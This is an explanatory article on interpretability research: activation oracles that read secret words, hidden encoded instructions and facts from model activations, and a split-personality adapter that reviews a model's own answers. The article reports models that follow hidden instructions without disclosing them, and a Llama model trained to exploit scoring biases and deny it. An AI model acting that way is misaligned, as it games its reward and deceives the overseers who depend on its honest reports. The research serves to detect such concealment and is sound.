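The oracle learned only from the activations of ordinary models, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, a model followed hidden, encoded instructions without mentioning them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals.

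A decoder could still succeed on a hidden instruction through "text inversion", by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. They gave the oracle activations for "My name is" followed by a person's name, then asked questions such as what that person's favourite food was. Reconstructing the sentence wouldn't reveal the answer, and the oracle had never learned about these people itself.

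For the open models, the oracle answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a decoder without training. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% when asked directly. The oracle can thus read some facts from activations, but asking the model worked far better when it was not withholding the answer. The facts may not have been present in the activations for the name alone, since a model can delay retrieving them until it processes the question.

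### When a decoder invents the answer

Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often guesses wrongly without indicating uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the LatentQA questions, because the activations may not contain the answers. They built new training questions from reasoning that the model itself had written. Another language model cut each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received only activations from the first part.

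With this and other changes, the oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%, although it still invented details often. Its answers also became less vague, which matters because a description that fits almost any text is hard to prove wrong and so can hide failure.

A simple check is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Agreement filters out random guesses but not consistent mistakes, such as those of a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer about the diamond every time.

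Some of the oracle's apparent failures also came only from misplaced thresholds. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy was 50%. But the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished flattery from non-flattery with an AUC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that one can often learn as much from the model's written reasoning as from an oracle. They expect oracles to be particularly useful when a model does much of its computation without writing it down.

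### A second personality as the reporter

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained the model to review its own answers instead of training a separate decoder. They added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and kept it off while the model answered. They then switched it on and asked for an honest review ending in "pass" or "fail". Because the adapter is off during the answer, training it to be honest can't change how the model normally behaves.

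The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a scoring system and to deny doing so. For example, the system favoured answers that mentioned a country's population, even when it was irrelevant. Half of the test responses exploited such a bias. The adapter's training examples contained none of these biases.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean responses passed | Average |
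|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, as an outsider | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on while rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter reading unaltered activations, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Adapter reading unaltered activations, trained on the secretive model's responses | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

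Dietz and colleagues' summary compares 96% accuracy with "near 0%", but the second figure is a detection rate. A reviewer that passes everything would detect nothing and still average 50% accuracy on this test. The outsider is a better baseline, though it may still be too weak because it had no training as a reviewer.

The adapter behind the 96% result is on while the network rereads the conversation, so the review uses altered activations rather than those from when the model wrote its answer. When the review has to use the original activations, accuracy falls to between 85% and 87%, still well above the outsider's 72.2%.

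The written reviews are stronger evidence that the method elicits hidden knowledge. They often named the specific bias behind a response, and many also named the fictional study in which it supposedly appeared. Those details weren't in the adapter's training data, and an outsider couldn't have guessed them, so they must have come from what the secretive model had learned.

The adapter could still become a human simulator, though it would be simulating Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the training reviews, rather than a human. Dietz and colleagues recognised that the adapter might learn to predict Claude's verdict from the visible text. They therefore showed Claude the model's responses to both a neutral instruction and one that encouraged bad behaviour, and told it which was which. This gave Claude, like the operator of the vault, more information than an outside observer. But the adapter could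 still learn to imitate a reviewer who is good at guessing the instruction.

Dietz and colleagues swapped the instructions between responses to estimate how much it relied on such clues. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own responses, and by 4.5 points for a Gemma model trained and tested on Qwen's. Since the second model had no intentions behind Qwen's responses, only visible clues could explain its loss. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points of the first model's loss to its knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate because the two models also learned from different data.

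The adapter did well on most kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training examples, but it detected invented statistics very poorly. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can make up a number without representing it as false. If so, the activations contain no information about the invention for a readout to report.
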